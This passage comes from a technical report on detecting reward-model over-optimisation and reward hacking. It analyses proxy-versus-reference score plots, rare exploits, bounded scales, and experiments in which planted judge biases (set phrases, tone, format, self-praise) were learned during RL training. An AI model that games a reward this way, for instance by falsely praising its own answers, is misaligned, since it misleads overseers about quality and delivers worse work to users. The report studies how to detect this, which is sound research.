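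The slope also depends on how the pressure is applied. Aouad and colleagues use exponential tilting as an idealised form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Tilting multiplies the probability of each response by exp(P/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. For normal scores, this shifts the averages but leaves the variances unchanged. At β = 0.8, tilting produces the same gap as best-of-16 from the same proxy, 1.25, but its slope against the mean is still 0.40, while best-of-16 has almost no slope.

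### Pooling the checkpoints

One might try to avoid these problems by putting responses from different checkpoints on one plot. Pooling equal numbers from n = 1 and n = 16 adds the distance between the two groups to the spread within them:

Var(P) = (2.00 + 0.59)/2 + 2.50²/4 = 2.85

Var(G) = (1.00 + 0.65)/2 + 1.25²/4 = 1.21

The covariance is 1.43 and the pooled slope is 0.47, which is higher than the slope in either group. One group is centred at a mean of 0 and a difference of 0, and the other at a mean of 1.87 and a difference of 1.25. The line joining these centres has a slope of 0.67, which raises the pooled slope.

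A pooled slope mostly shows whether the gap is larger in groups with higher average scores. That can be useful, but it is a different question from whether the proxy's error grows with quality among responses from one model. A plot of the gap against n would show the pooled relationship more directly.

Pooling can also hide severe over-optimisation. Suppose P rose by 2.5 between two checkpoints while G fell by 2.5, with the spread in each group the same as at n = 1. The average of P and G would not change, so the second group would lie directly above the first on the plot, and the pooled slope would be 0.40, the same as within each group.

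### Why quality keeps rising in this model

True quality improves at every step in the first model, from 0 at n = 1 to 1.66 at n = 64, so there is no over-optimisation despite the large gap and the positive slope at small n. A developer who stopped sampling because of either signal would lose quality.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call this pattern benign in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They study responses whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, and show that as the threshold rises, the correlation between proxy and goal goes to zero while the goal keeps increasing. Best-of-n behaves similarly here, with the correlation falling from 0.71 at n = 1 to 0.48 at n = 16. Their result about the goal assumes that quality varies more than the error, but in this model the two vary equally. When the errors are independent, the formula for E[G | P] shows that the goal also keeps increasing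 in the equal case.

They also allow the error to depend on quality. If both are normal, expected quality is still a straight-line function of P, so it cannot rise and then fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* argues similarly that independent normal noise alone cannot explain its own experiments, where the reference score eventually fell.

Aouad and colleagues nevertheless find the normal model useful. They compare reward optimisation to choosing among independent normal draws using noisy feedback, and derive a scaling law that explains 97–99% of the variation in peak gains when the preference labels are noise-free. This is good evidence about how high quality can get, but much weaker evidence about what happens after the peak, because they recorded each proxy's gain at its best n.

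The quality of the selected response also depends on the shape of the noise. Gui and colleagues study independent errors when true quality has an upper limit. With normal errors, best-of-n keeps approaching that limit. With Laplace errors, which have somewhat heavier tails, quality levels off. With Student-t errors, whose tails are heavier still, an extreme score is eventually almost uninformative about quality, and the selected response becomes no better than a random one. In their simulations with up to 512 samples and evenly spread quality, quality fell from its peak at all six levels of correlation when the Student-t errors had between 2.5 and 6 degrees of freedom.

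*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives a related result for training with a KL penalty. When errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty lets quality grow without limit. When errors are heavy-tailed, some models get an arbitrarily high reward while being no better than the starting model. The paper also reports measurements of the tails of real reward models, which were consistent with light-tailed error. This makes very large random errors a less likely explanation for over-optimisation, but a reward model can also fail on one particular kind of response.

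### Rare exploits land in the middle

An exploit is a response that earns a high proxy score because of a fault in the proxy. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) describes the learned reward as a weighted average of quality and a spurious feature, and shows that the spurious feature can dominate selection as training becomes more aggressive.

In this example, the proxy and the reference each score two responses from 0 to 10. An honest answer gets 9 from both, so its mean is 9 and its difference is 0. An exploit gets 9 from the proxy and 2 from the reference, so its mean is 5.5 and its difference is 7. Although the proxy gives them the same score, the exploit appears among the average responses, leaving only honest answers at the right-hand edge of the plot.

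The second model has 1,000 possible responses, all equally likely. For 990 of them, the proxy score equals the true quality: 300 score 3, 400 score 5, 288 score 7 and 2 score 9. The other 10 are exploits with a proxy score of 9 and a true quality of 2. Best-of-n breaks ties at random.

| n | Mean P | Mean G | Gap | Slope against the mean | Slope against P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.02 | 4.95 | 0.07 | +0.01 | +0.11 |
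| 8 | 7.07 | 6.53 | 0.54 | −1.64 | +1.74 |
| 16 | 7.34 | 6.32 | 1.02 | −3.16 | +2.84 |
| 64 | 8.08 | 4.94 | 3.14 | −2.81 | +2.92 |

As in Wahi's five-output example, true quality rises and then falls. It peaks at n = 8 and is back to its starting value by n = 64, where 45% of the selected responses are exploits. The proxy score rises throughout, so this is over-optimisation in the strict sense.

The slope against the mean is close to zero at first and then becomes steeply negative, because G varies far more than P among the selected responses. Their proxy scores are all fairly high, whereas their true quality ranges from 2 to 9. A negative slope is therefore the warning sign in this model, but it would be a poor guide to when to stop, because the slope is already −1.64 at n = 8, when selection helps most.

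Pooling equal numbers of responses from n = 1 and n = 64 makes matters worse, giving a slope of −0.17. The first model gave a pooled slope of 0.47 when selection was entirely beneficial, so a researcher who used the size of the pooled slope to measure danger would wrongly judge the first case more dangerous than this one.

### When changing scatter reveals the exploits

A few large residuals affect the test for heteroscedasticity strongly if they lie near one end of the plot and hardly at all if they lie near the middle. At n = 1, the exploits are at 5.5 on the mean axis, close to the average position of 4.99. A sample of 400 responses would contain about four exploits, and the expected t-statistic is only 1.3, even though the reward model's score for each exploit is wrong by seven points.

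The test detects the exploits more easily when the model is weaker. If every honest answer were two points worse, the same exploits would lie well to the right of the honest answers, and the t-statistic would be about 4.9. If honest answers were mostly 7s and 8s, the exploits would lie to the left, and the scatter would appear to widen towards poor answers. Whether the test works therefore depends on how good the honest answers are, which is unrelated to how dangerous the fault is.

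Plotting the difference against P instead of the mean moves the exploits to the right-hand edge. For the original 400 responses, this raises the t-statistic for changing scatter from 1.3 to 6.9. At n = 16, it raises it from 1.6 to 16.7. The value against the mean is low at n = 16 because the exploits are so common that the fitted line tilts towards them, which leaves little pattern in the residuals. These figures somewhat overstate how well the test works, because the honest answers in this model have no scatter of their own.

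### A scale with two ends

Any score with a minimum and a maximum also produces changing scatter by itself. On a scale from 0 to 10, a response with a mean of 5 could have scores of 10 and 0, a difference of 10. A response with a mean of 9 must have two scores of at least 8, so the difference cannot exceed 2. In general,

|P − G| ≤ 2 × the distance from the mean to the nearer end of the scale

The possible points form a diamond that is widest in the middle, so an exploit can never appear at the far right of the plot.

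The narrowing begins well before scores reach the ends of the scale. Suppose that the proxy and the reference each award a point for every one of ten criteria that a response seems to meet, and that each judgement is an independent yes or no with the same probability of yes. The standard deviation of P − G is 2.24 when the average score is 5 and 1.34 when it is 9. The limits of agreement would therefore tighten by 40% as responses improved during training, even though neither the proxy nor the reference had become more reliable.

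The effect on the test depends on where the responses' scores lie. If they are spread evenly around 5, the scatter widens and then narrows, and a straight line fitted to the absolute residuals may not show either change. If most of them are above 5, the scatter narrows towards the right. This is the left-opening fan that looked like a danger sign in the simulations by Gui and colleagues described earlier. A successful model scored on a bounded scale would produce this fan even if its proxy had no exploitable fault.

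### Reading the plot against the proxy score

When P is on the horizontal axis, the range of possible differences stays the same width but shifts upwards as P increases. At P = 9, the reference can be anything from 0 to 10, so the difference can be anything from −1 to 9. Two unrelated scores, each spread evenly from 0 to 10, would give a slope of 1, because the expected reference score is 5 whatever the proxy score is.

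A slope of 1 is a useful threshold because above it, expected quality falls as the proxy score P rises. At a slope of exactly 1, quality doesn't change, and at 0 it rises by as much as P. In the first model the slope is 0.50, so expected quality rises by half a point for each extra point of proxy score. In the second, average quality drops from 7 among responses with a proxy score of 7 to 3.17 among those with a score of 9, so the slope over that interval is 2.92.

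The threshold does not depend on the unit of the proxy, because stretching P cannot turn a rise in expected quality into a fall. It is also directly relevant to over-optimisation, because Gui and colleagues prove that the average quality of best-of-n can fall as n increases only if expected quality falls somewhere as the proxy's ranking rises. Subtracting G from P does not help to find this threshold, and plotting G directly against P would show the same turn more clearly.

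A single line fitted to all the responses can still hide the fault. At n = 1 in the second model, the fitted slope against P is only 0.11, because the fault affects only 1% of responses. The slope near the top of the proxy's range has to be estimated separately, which requires enough reference scores for high-scoring responses. A random sample of 400 would contain about five with a proxy score of 9. A researcher could instead obtain reference scores mainly for responses with high P, since choosing responses by P doesn't bias the estimate of quality at each P.

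Gui and colleagues tested a version of this idea on real reward models. Using public sets of 32 responses per prompt, they compared the average correctness of the eighth that the proxy ranked highest with the overall average. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks, and the top eighth was worse than average in six of the 65 combinations, all involving code generation. One model, Eurus-RM-7B, did best at n = 2 and lost 5.9 percentage points of correctness by n = 32. Three others did worse with any selection, losing between 7.6 and 17.1 points. Faults at the top of the scale therefore seem to be uncommon but sometimes severe.

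The measure scored 0.983 at predicting where limiting n would help, on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. Ordinary ranking accuracy, which does not focus on the top of the ranking, scored 0.972, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

The top eighth may also be too broad. In the second model its average quality is 6.6, above the overall 4.95, because honest 7s greatly outnumber the exploits. Gui and colleagues show that a fault confined to a share δ of responses has little effect until n approaches 1/δ, and they warn against assuming that a rising curve will keep rising beyond the number of responses tested. A trained model can also learn to write exploits that almost never appeared among the starting model's responses, so the relation between P and G has to be measured again on the trained model's output.

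## A small reward model judged by a larger one

The previous section used invented models, in which true quality is known exactly. With a real chatbot, measuring how quality changes as optimisation pressure grows would take an enormous number of human judgements, so researchers often replace people with a larger reward model and use its score as the reference G. Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI established this design in 2022 with *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and much later work builds on their curves.

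### A reference with 6 billion parameters

The reference was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, OpenAI's early work on training language models with human feedback. Gao and colleagues created 100,000 synthetic comparisons by sampling pairs of responses to the same prompt and always marking the one with the higher reference score as preferred. They held back 10% for validation and trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the reference is usually much larger than the proxy because human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture fully, and the difference in size imitates that limitation.

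They then optimised against each proxy using best-of-n, with n up to 60,000, and using reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty. The table shows what best-of-n selected for one question, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with a 12-million-parameter proxy. The last two columns were calculated for this report.

| n | Subject of the selected answer | P | G | Difference | Mean |
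|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 | 0.33 | −0.36 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 | −0.25 | 0.36 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 | 1.23 | 0.28 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

The answer to the riddle is a sponge, which best-of-10 selected but best-of-100 did not. The reference score falls and then recovers, so this single question shows no clear trend. The reference also scores the pothole above the sponge, which shows that G is only a proxy for true quality. A later section covers errors that both reward models make.

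### Two curves for the reference score

Averaged over many questions, the reference score follows a smooth curve. Gao and colleagues write it in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

best-of-n: G = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: G = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast the reference score rises at first and β how strongly the curve bends down. Both depend on the proxy, and larger proxies have a smaller β. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The formula for the reinforcement learning curve cannot hold near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

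Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, a divergence of about 6. Only then did they collect data up to n = 60,000, a divergence of about 10, and the formula still fitted well. No formula they tried satisfactorily predicted the proxy score, which grows roughly in proportion to d but bends slightly.

They attribute the difference between the proxy's slope and α to regressional Goodhart, the selection of lucky errors described in the previous section. They think β mostly reflects "extremal Goodhart", in which optimisation produces responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

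### How calibration changes the gap

Before comparing the scores, Gao and colleagues shifted each reward model's scores so that the starting model's average was zero, and rescaled the reference scores to a variance of 1. They also multiplied each proxy's scores by a constant, chosen so that score differences best predicted the reference's preferences on validation data.

This last step resembles the regression calibration in Hopkins's simulation, because it shrinks the scores of a noisy proxy. In the normal model of the previous section, halving P would make it equal to the expected quality at every score. The gap of 1.25 at n = 16 would then disappear, although best-of-16 would still choose the same responses. The size of the gap between two reward models therefore depends on how researchers calibrated them, even when they did so sensibly.

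With calibration held constant, the gap can still be informative. Gao and colleagues optimised language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. The larger model started with better responses and gained less from optimisation, but the gap and the KL divergence at which the reference score peaked were almost the same for both. This suggests that the gap depends more on the proxy than on the model being optimised. However, they compared only two sizes, and they did not think either model could deliberately manipulate the proxy, which a much more capable model might be able to do.

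Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning also widened the gap between the proxy and reference scores. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence without measurably changing the reference score, so the responses were no worse by the experiment's only measure of quality.

### A path with a threshold of 2

The published curves give averages, so they cannot show the slope or scatter among individual responses at one checkpoint. They allow a simpler plot of the average difference between the two scores against their average, with one point per checkpoint and the points joined in order of increasing optimisation pressure.

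Suppose a little more pressure changes the average proxy score by ΔP and the average reference score by ΔG. The difference changes by ΔP − ΔG and the mean by half of ΔP + ΔG, so

path slope = 2(ΔP − ΔG) / (ΔP + ΔG)

At the peak of the reference curve, ΔG is zero while ΔP is still positive, so the formula for the path slope reduces to 2ΔP/ΔP = 2. This holds whatever the scales of the two scores. Multiplying P by a positive number changes the top and bottom of the formula equally, and multiplying G has no effect because ΔG is zero. Adding a constant to either score also leaves the slope unchanged.

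If the reference rises half as fast as the proxy, the path's slope is 0.67. If the reference falls half as fast as the proxy rises, the slope is 6. If it falls equally fast, the mean stops changing and the path is vertical. If it falls even faster, the path turns back to the left and its slope is negative and steeper than −2. So as long as the proxy is rising, over-optimisation as measured by the reference produces a path steeper than 2 in either direction.

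The next table gives an example with invented coefficients, P = d and G = d(0.8 − 0.2d). The second column gives the number of samples best-of-n needs to reach each d.

| d | n | P | G | Difference | Mean | Path slope | Path slope if P is halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 147 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 22,000 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 4.67 | 18.00 |

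Halving P changes the slope everywhere except at the peak. These slopes are for the smooth curve, but a researcher has only a few checkpoints and must join them with straight lines. The line from d = 1 to d = 2 has a slope of 1.33 and the line from d = 2 to d = 3 has a slope of 3. Because the slope goes from below 2 to above 2, the peak must be near the middle checkpoint. Without that checkpoint, the line from d = 1 to d = 3 would have a slope of exactly 2, because G is 0.6 at both ends, and the plot would not show that quality rose and fell in between.

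The path also distinguishes the two invented models from the previous section, which the slope among individual responses did not. In the normal model, where quality keeps improving, the path is a straight line with a slope of 0.67. In the model with rare exploits, the slope is 0.26 between n = 1 and n = 8, more than 10 between n = 8 and n = 16, and about −6.5 between n = 16 and n = 64. The computer-use agent from the first section, trained against CUAJudge, had a path slope of 1.42, which agrees with the slight rise in its rule-based pass rate.

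### Why not just plot the reference?

The path slope passes 2 when the reference score stops rising, but anyone who has the reference scores can see that directly, so the subtraction and division add no information about the peak. They can also make the result harder to read. When the mean barely changes, the slope becomes very large, and a small error in either average can flip its sign.

The proxy score still helps explain why the reference score has stopped improving. In the normal model, going from 1 sample to 4 raises quality by 0.73, while going from 16 to 64 raises it by only 0.41. The proxy's gains shrink in the same proportion, so the path slope stays at 0.67. The slowdown therefore comes from the search running out of better responses, not from a failing proxy, though the reference curve alone could suggest either. If both scores fall, perhaps because training has become unstable,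 the path slope stays between −2 and 2, which also distinguishes this case from over-optimisation.

Plotting the reference score against the proxy score also makes it easier to compare optimisation methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, so the two methods look very different when plotted against divergence but much more alike when plotted against the proxy score. Reinforcement learning has a larger gap between the proxy and reference scores at first but eventually reaches a higher reference score.

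That last graph, of G against P, contains all the information in the path. Rotating it by 45 degrees and stretching it gives the difference-against-mean plot, where points with the same reference score lie on a line of slope 2. For average scores, the graph of G against P is easier to read, because the reference score peaks where the curve is flat.

The difference-against-mean plot is more informative when it shows individual responses. An average gap of one point could mean that the proxy overrates every response by one point, or that it overrates a tenth of them by ten points. The developer would need to fix different things in each case. Published curves cannot be used to tell the two cases apart, so researchers would have to save both models' scores for every response.

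### Why the responses must be fresh

The responses plotted have to come from the current model. Suppose a researcher scores a fixed set of 400 responses before training and again after 1,000 training steps. The proxy, the reference and the responses have not changed, so every point is in the same place. The chatbot may have learned to write nonsense that the proxy scores highly, but the plot can't show this because none of that nonsense is in the set.

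A fixed test set might still predict which reward models will cause trouble. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, tested this with 14 reward models and 500 mathematics problems. They sampled 1,024 solutions per problem, applied best-of-n and fitted the best-of-n formula from 2022 to both the proxy and the reference score. Their measure of over-optimisation, γ, is

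γ = area between the two curves / area under the reference curve

The reference was another reward model in one version and the correctness of the answer in another. They then measured how well a reward model's score on various test sets predicted γ. The table gives the proportion of variation in γ explained (r²) for two language models when correctness was the reference.

| Correct solutions in the test set | Incorrect solutions | MetaMATH-Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
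|---|---|---|---|
| One by a person | One by GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| The same, rewritten by GPT-4o | One by GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| One by GPT-4o in three styles | One by GPT-4o in three styles | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| One by a person, rewritten by GPT-4o | One by a randomly chosen model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Three by various models | Three by various models | 0.94 | 0.84 |

The first row follows the mathematics part of RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, and predicts almost nothing. Kim and colleagues think part of the problem is length. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens (words or parts of words) and the machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could tell them apart without judging the mathematics. The third row follows another benchmark, RM-Bench, and predicts somewhat better. The last row shows that a fixed set can predict γ very well if it contains responses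 from many models. However, 14 reward models is a small sample for estimating such figures.

But γ measures the gap rather than lost quality. In the normal model the proxy score is always twice the reference score, so γ is exactly 1 even though quality never falls. Standardising the proxy first reduces γ to 0.41. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, likewise treats the gap between the two curves as the degree of over-optimisation, which combines the harmless part of the gap with the part that lowers quality. Kim and colleagues do show that γ is useful in practice, since it explained more than 70% of the variation in mathematics results after reinforcement learning. They also found that the test sets that best predicted γ were not the best predictors of those results, and they advise against designing benchmarks purely to match γ.

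*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, an earlier study with a similar title, found no consistent benefit from fresh responses. Wen, Lou and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same data with different proportions of the labels reversed, and used each in turn as the reference for the others. When they replaced the benchmark's responses with responses from the language model they were going to optimise, the rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy and the result of optimisation fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-n and rose from 0.61 to 0.65 for reinforcement learning. However, these responses came from the model before optimisation, so they could not include the kinds of response that only training would produce.

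Wen and colleagues also found that proxies of similar accuracy could behave very differently. At high divergence, the reference score hardly fell when the reference was the reward model trained on the original labels, but it fell for nearly every proxy when the reference was the one trained with 15% of labels reversed. Whether an experiment shows over-optimisation can therefore depend on the choice of reference.

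### The same test scores, four different outcomes

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reward Bias Substitution* that a fixed test set cannot always show what happens when one bias in a reward model, such as a preference for long answers, is corrected. The correction can succeed, succeed while making another bias worse, merely replace one bias with another, or go too far and remove something useful. They construct four cases, one for each outcome, in which the reward model, the correction and the test set are identical and only the starting language model differs. Any score computed on the test set is the same in all four cases, even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every response in it.

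Their second, more encouraging theorem shows that an evaluator who also has responses from the models trained before and after the correction can tell the four outcomes apart. The evaluator needs a way to measure true reward and a list of the other biases to watch.

These theorems are compatible with the high correlations that Kim and colleagues report, because a test set can predict well on average across many reward models and still fail to distinguish particular cases. The theorems concern changes to a proxy, whereas in over-optimisation the proxy usually stays the same. A test set can fail in both situations for the same reason, which is that training moves the model towards responses that the test set does not represent.

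Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with reinforcement learning and subtracted a penalty for length from the reward. With the strongest penalty, the average response shortened from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%, and the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, so a developer who checked only that would have missed the problem. Runs without the penalty kept their original accuracy, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

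### More comparisons, more room to optimise

Gao and colleagues found that more training data raised the reference score and reduced over-optimisation, but they could not find a clean formula for the effect. Aouad and colleagues gave one in September 2026. It is the square-root law described in the first section, in which log M sets the useful limit on KL divergence, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy.

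The divergence of best-of-n is roughly log n − 1. If the limit on divergence grows with log M, then n can grow in proportion to M, so twice as many comparisons justify about twice as many samples. But if the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range in the study, would raise the gain by only 40%.

The data support slow growth more clearly than they support the square root. For the smallest proxy, with noise-free labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gains and log M explained 99.0%, a difference that could easily be chance. The square root fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies, also with noise-free labels. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the formula with human preferences or with models trained against the proxy.

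The threshold of 2 carries over from one proxy to another, unlike a safe n or KL divergence, because it refers to the reference's behaviour. The size of the gap transfers less easily because Aouad and colleagues divide each proxy's scores by that proxy's own standard deviation. One unit of proxy score can therefore mean different things for two proxies trained on different amounts of data.

### Stopping when outside evaluations fall

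*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stopping rule that does not use the proxy score. The program monitors training runs on a shared computer cluster and stops a run when its score on an outside evaluation falls twice in a row. It then keeps the best checkpoint and frees the processors for other work. If the proxy score is still rising, two falls in a row are equivalent to a path steeper than 2 over two successive steps.

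In the main test, the rule stopped 99% of the over-optimised runs and 1.5% of the healthy ones, and 98% of the runs it stopped were over-optimised. A competing rule, which stopped a run when its training loss levelled off, stopped 38% of the over-optimised runs and 25% of the healthy ones. Checking after every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned computation, while checking after every 30% saved less than 1%.

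Zhang and colleagues simulated all of these runs. They modelled the over-optimised ones on the 2022 curves, with a clear peak followed by a fall, and made the healthy ones rise until the end. They say the main test still missing is a replay on real training records. Real runs may also level off, which their simulation doesn't cover. If quality is flat and the errors in six evaluations are independent, there is a 52% chance of seeing two falls in a row at least once (calculated for this report). Stopping such a run would sacrifice little quality, but it would be wrong to conclude that the run was over-optimised.

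Even in the simulation, more noise makes the rule less reliable. When the standard deviation of the evaluation error rose to 0.12, the share of stopped runs that were truly over-optimised fell to 81%, and the rule missed 30% of over-optimised runs. The same noise would affect the path slope, which depends on the same change in the reference score. Scoring more responses at each checkpoint would help both methods, but adding the proxy score would not make it any clearer whether the reference score had really fallen.

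## A judge with a deliberately added bias

When the proxy and the reference are separate neural networks, as in the 2022 experiments, it is hard to say why they score a given response differently. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this by building a proxy with a known fault. In their test environment, CHERRL, the proxy score always either equals the reference score or is 0.5 higher, so simple algebra gives the whole difference-against-mean plot.

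### Half a point for a phrase

In rubric-based reinforcement learning, a language model acts as the judge and scores each response against a written list of criteria. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on two sets of prompts: the medical conversations of HealthBench and the instruction-following tasks of VerInstruct. A 27-billion-parameter model judged each response on a scale from 0 to 1. The same model also checked separately whether the response contained a planted feature. The proxy score was

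P = G + 0.5 × B

where G is the ordinary judge's score, called the clean score below, and B is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent.

There were four planted features: specific words or phrases (such as "empower" on VerInstruct and "feel free" on HealthBench), a polite or reassuring tone, a rigid three-part format, and self-praise, such as a closing note that the response meets every requirement. Each feature was tested on both sets of prompts. In six of the eight settings, the model learned to exploit the bonus, and the proxy score kept rising while the clean score levelled off or fell. No hacking appeared for tone on VerInstruct or for format on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suspect that these features were too rare there for the model to discover them in the time available.

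### Dating the onset

Wang and colleagues date the onset of hacking from the gap and the share of high-scoring responses that contain the feature, each smoothed over five training steps. They try thresholds of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 for the gap and 15, 20, 25 and 30% for the share. For each of the 12 combinations, they find the first step at which both reach their thresholds, and they take the most common of these steps as the onset. The table gives the earliest and latest steps in brackets. It also compares each model with one trained on the same prompts without the bonus, using IFBench (a test of instruction following) for VerInstruct and HealthBench's own benchmark for HealthBench.

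| Prompts | Planted feature | Onset step | Benchmark, no bonus | Benchmark, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Words | 116 (115–161) | 33.3 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 (301–443) | 33.3 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 33.3 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 (68–79) | 47.4 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Words | 91 (91–95) | 47.4 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 47.4 | 36.1 |

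Self-praise took hold last and did the most damage on both sets of prompts. Before training, the model scored 31.7 on IFBench and 42.8 on HealthBench. The HealthBench models that exploited words or tone still finished slightly above their starting score, so the bonus cancelled most of the benefit of training.

Neither signal includes the clean score, so the onset marks when the feature spreads, which may happen before quality stops improving. The gap could pass 0.12 while the path slope from the previous section is still below 2.

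The exact steps may also be unreliable, because Wang and colleagues report only one onset for each setting. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied reward hacking in models trained to write code and found that the onset varied substantially between repeated runs. It therefore predicts a distribution of onset steps instead of a single step.

### Two rows of points

For a response without the feature, the difference is 0 and the mean of the two scores is G. For a response with the feature, the difference is 0.5 and the mean is G + 0.25. The plot therefore consists of two horizontal rows of points, with the upper row shifted 0.25 to the right.

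If a share p of the responses carries the feature, then

gap = 0.5p

variance of the differences = 0.25 × p(1 − p)

The slope also depends on whether the feature goes with good answers. Let a be the average clean score of responses with the feature minus the average of those without it, and let V be the average variance of clean scores within the two groups. Then

slope = 0.5 × p(1 − p)(a + 0.25) / [V + p(1 − p)(a + 0.25)²]

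The next table uses an invented but plausible standard deviation of 0.25 for clean scores within each group. The last three columns show the slope when responses with the feature are as good as, slightly better than, and much worse than those without it.

| Share p | Gap | Standard deviation of differences | Slope, a = 0 | Slope, a = +0.1 | Slope, a = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.11 | +0.09 | +0.12 | −0.06 |
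| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | +0.28 | +0.34 | −0.18 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | +0.40 | +0.47 | −0.28 |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 | +0.28 | +0.34 | −0.18 |
| 0.95 | 0.475 | 0.11 | +0.09 | +0.12 | −0.06 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A slope test would work well early on. With 400 responses and a share of 5%, the expected t-statistic is about 4.3 when a is 0. But the gap is just as easy to detect, with a t-statistic of about 4.6, and the gap keeps growing as the feature spreads. The slope and the scatter are the same at 95% as at 5%, so neither can be used to tell how far the exploitation has gone.

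### Scatter that rises and then disappears

The scatter is largest when half the responses carry the feature and vanishes when all of them do. Every difference is then 0.5, so the slope is zero and both limits of agreement are 0.5. The plot looks the same as it would for a proxy with a constant bias, which affects neither selection nor training. In a real reward model with other random errors, the scatter would fall to its original level instead of to zero, which would be no easier to notice.

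The resemblance is misleading because the bonus is constant only across the responses that the model now writes. A response without the phrase would lose half a point, which could outweigh a large improvement in clean quality, so training keeps the phrase. Deleting the phrase from some responses and scoring them again can distinguish the two cases, because the planted bias would disappear while a true constant bias would remain. The Evaluator Stress Test of Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) uses a similar idea to separate a score's sensitivity to features such as format from improvements in content.

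Another way is to add responses from the starting model to the plot. If none of them has the feature and all the current ones do, an equal mix gives p = 0.5 and restores the maximum scatter. Measuring how the gap changes between the two checkpoints would detect the same problem with less work.

The training method helps explain why the middle stage can pass quickly. Wang and colleagues used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several responses to each prompt and compares each reward with the group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) shows that when the reward is a simple yes or no, the strength of the learning signal is proportional to √[p(1 − p)], where p is the probability of a yes. The standard deviation of the differences in CHERRL is proportional to the same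 quantity. This suggests that scatter on the plot tracks how strongly the bonus is steering training at that moment, although the match is only approximate because CHERRL's reward also includes the clean score.

Wang and colleagues measured how fast the planted phrase spread on HealthBench. Among high-scoring responses, the share with the phrase was 20% at step 93, 40% at step 103 and 60% at step 111. If the share among all responses was similar, the scatter peaked within those 18 steps. A team that saved a checkpoint every 100 steps could miss most of the rise and fall.

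The format bias on VerInstruct spread much more slowly, from 20% at step 171 to 30% at step 311. The format seems to be difficult for Qwen3-4B, which produced it in only 66% of 300 trials when directly asked, compared with at least 95% for the other features. If the trained model's rate also stopped rising near 66%, the standard deviation would stay at about 0.24, close to its maximum. The warning in the plot would therefore last longest for the bias that the model was worst at exploiting.

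A change in scatter along the horizontal axis is no more reliable. Suppose clean scores are roughly normal with an average of 0.5 and the feature is unrelated to quality. When the feature's share is 20%, the standard deviation of the differences rises from 0.11 at a mean of 0.25 to 0.25 at a mean of 1, so the fan opens to the right. When the share is 80%, it falls from 0.25 to 0.11 over the same range, and the fan opens to the left. The direction depends on how common the feature is, even though the judge's bias is the same in both cases.

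Correlation has the same weakness. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) includes a detector for games and simulated robots that raises an alarm when the correlation between proxy and true reward drops by more than 0.5. With the assumptions in the table and a = 0, the correlation between P and G falls from 1 to 0.71 when half the responses have the feature, then rises back to 1. The largest drop is therefore 0.29, so a detector with that threshold would never raise an alarm.

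### The slope and the odds ratio

Wang and colleagues wanted to explain why some features took hold by step 68 and others only after step 450. They used the first 60 steps, before any hacking had begun, to calculate

odds ratio = odds of the feature in successful responses / odds of the feature in unsuccessful responses
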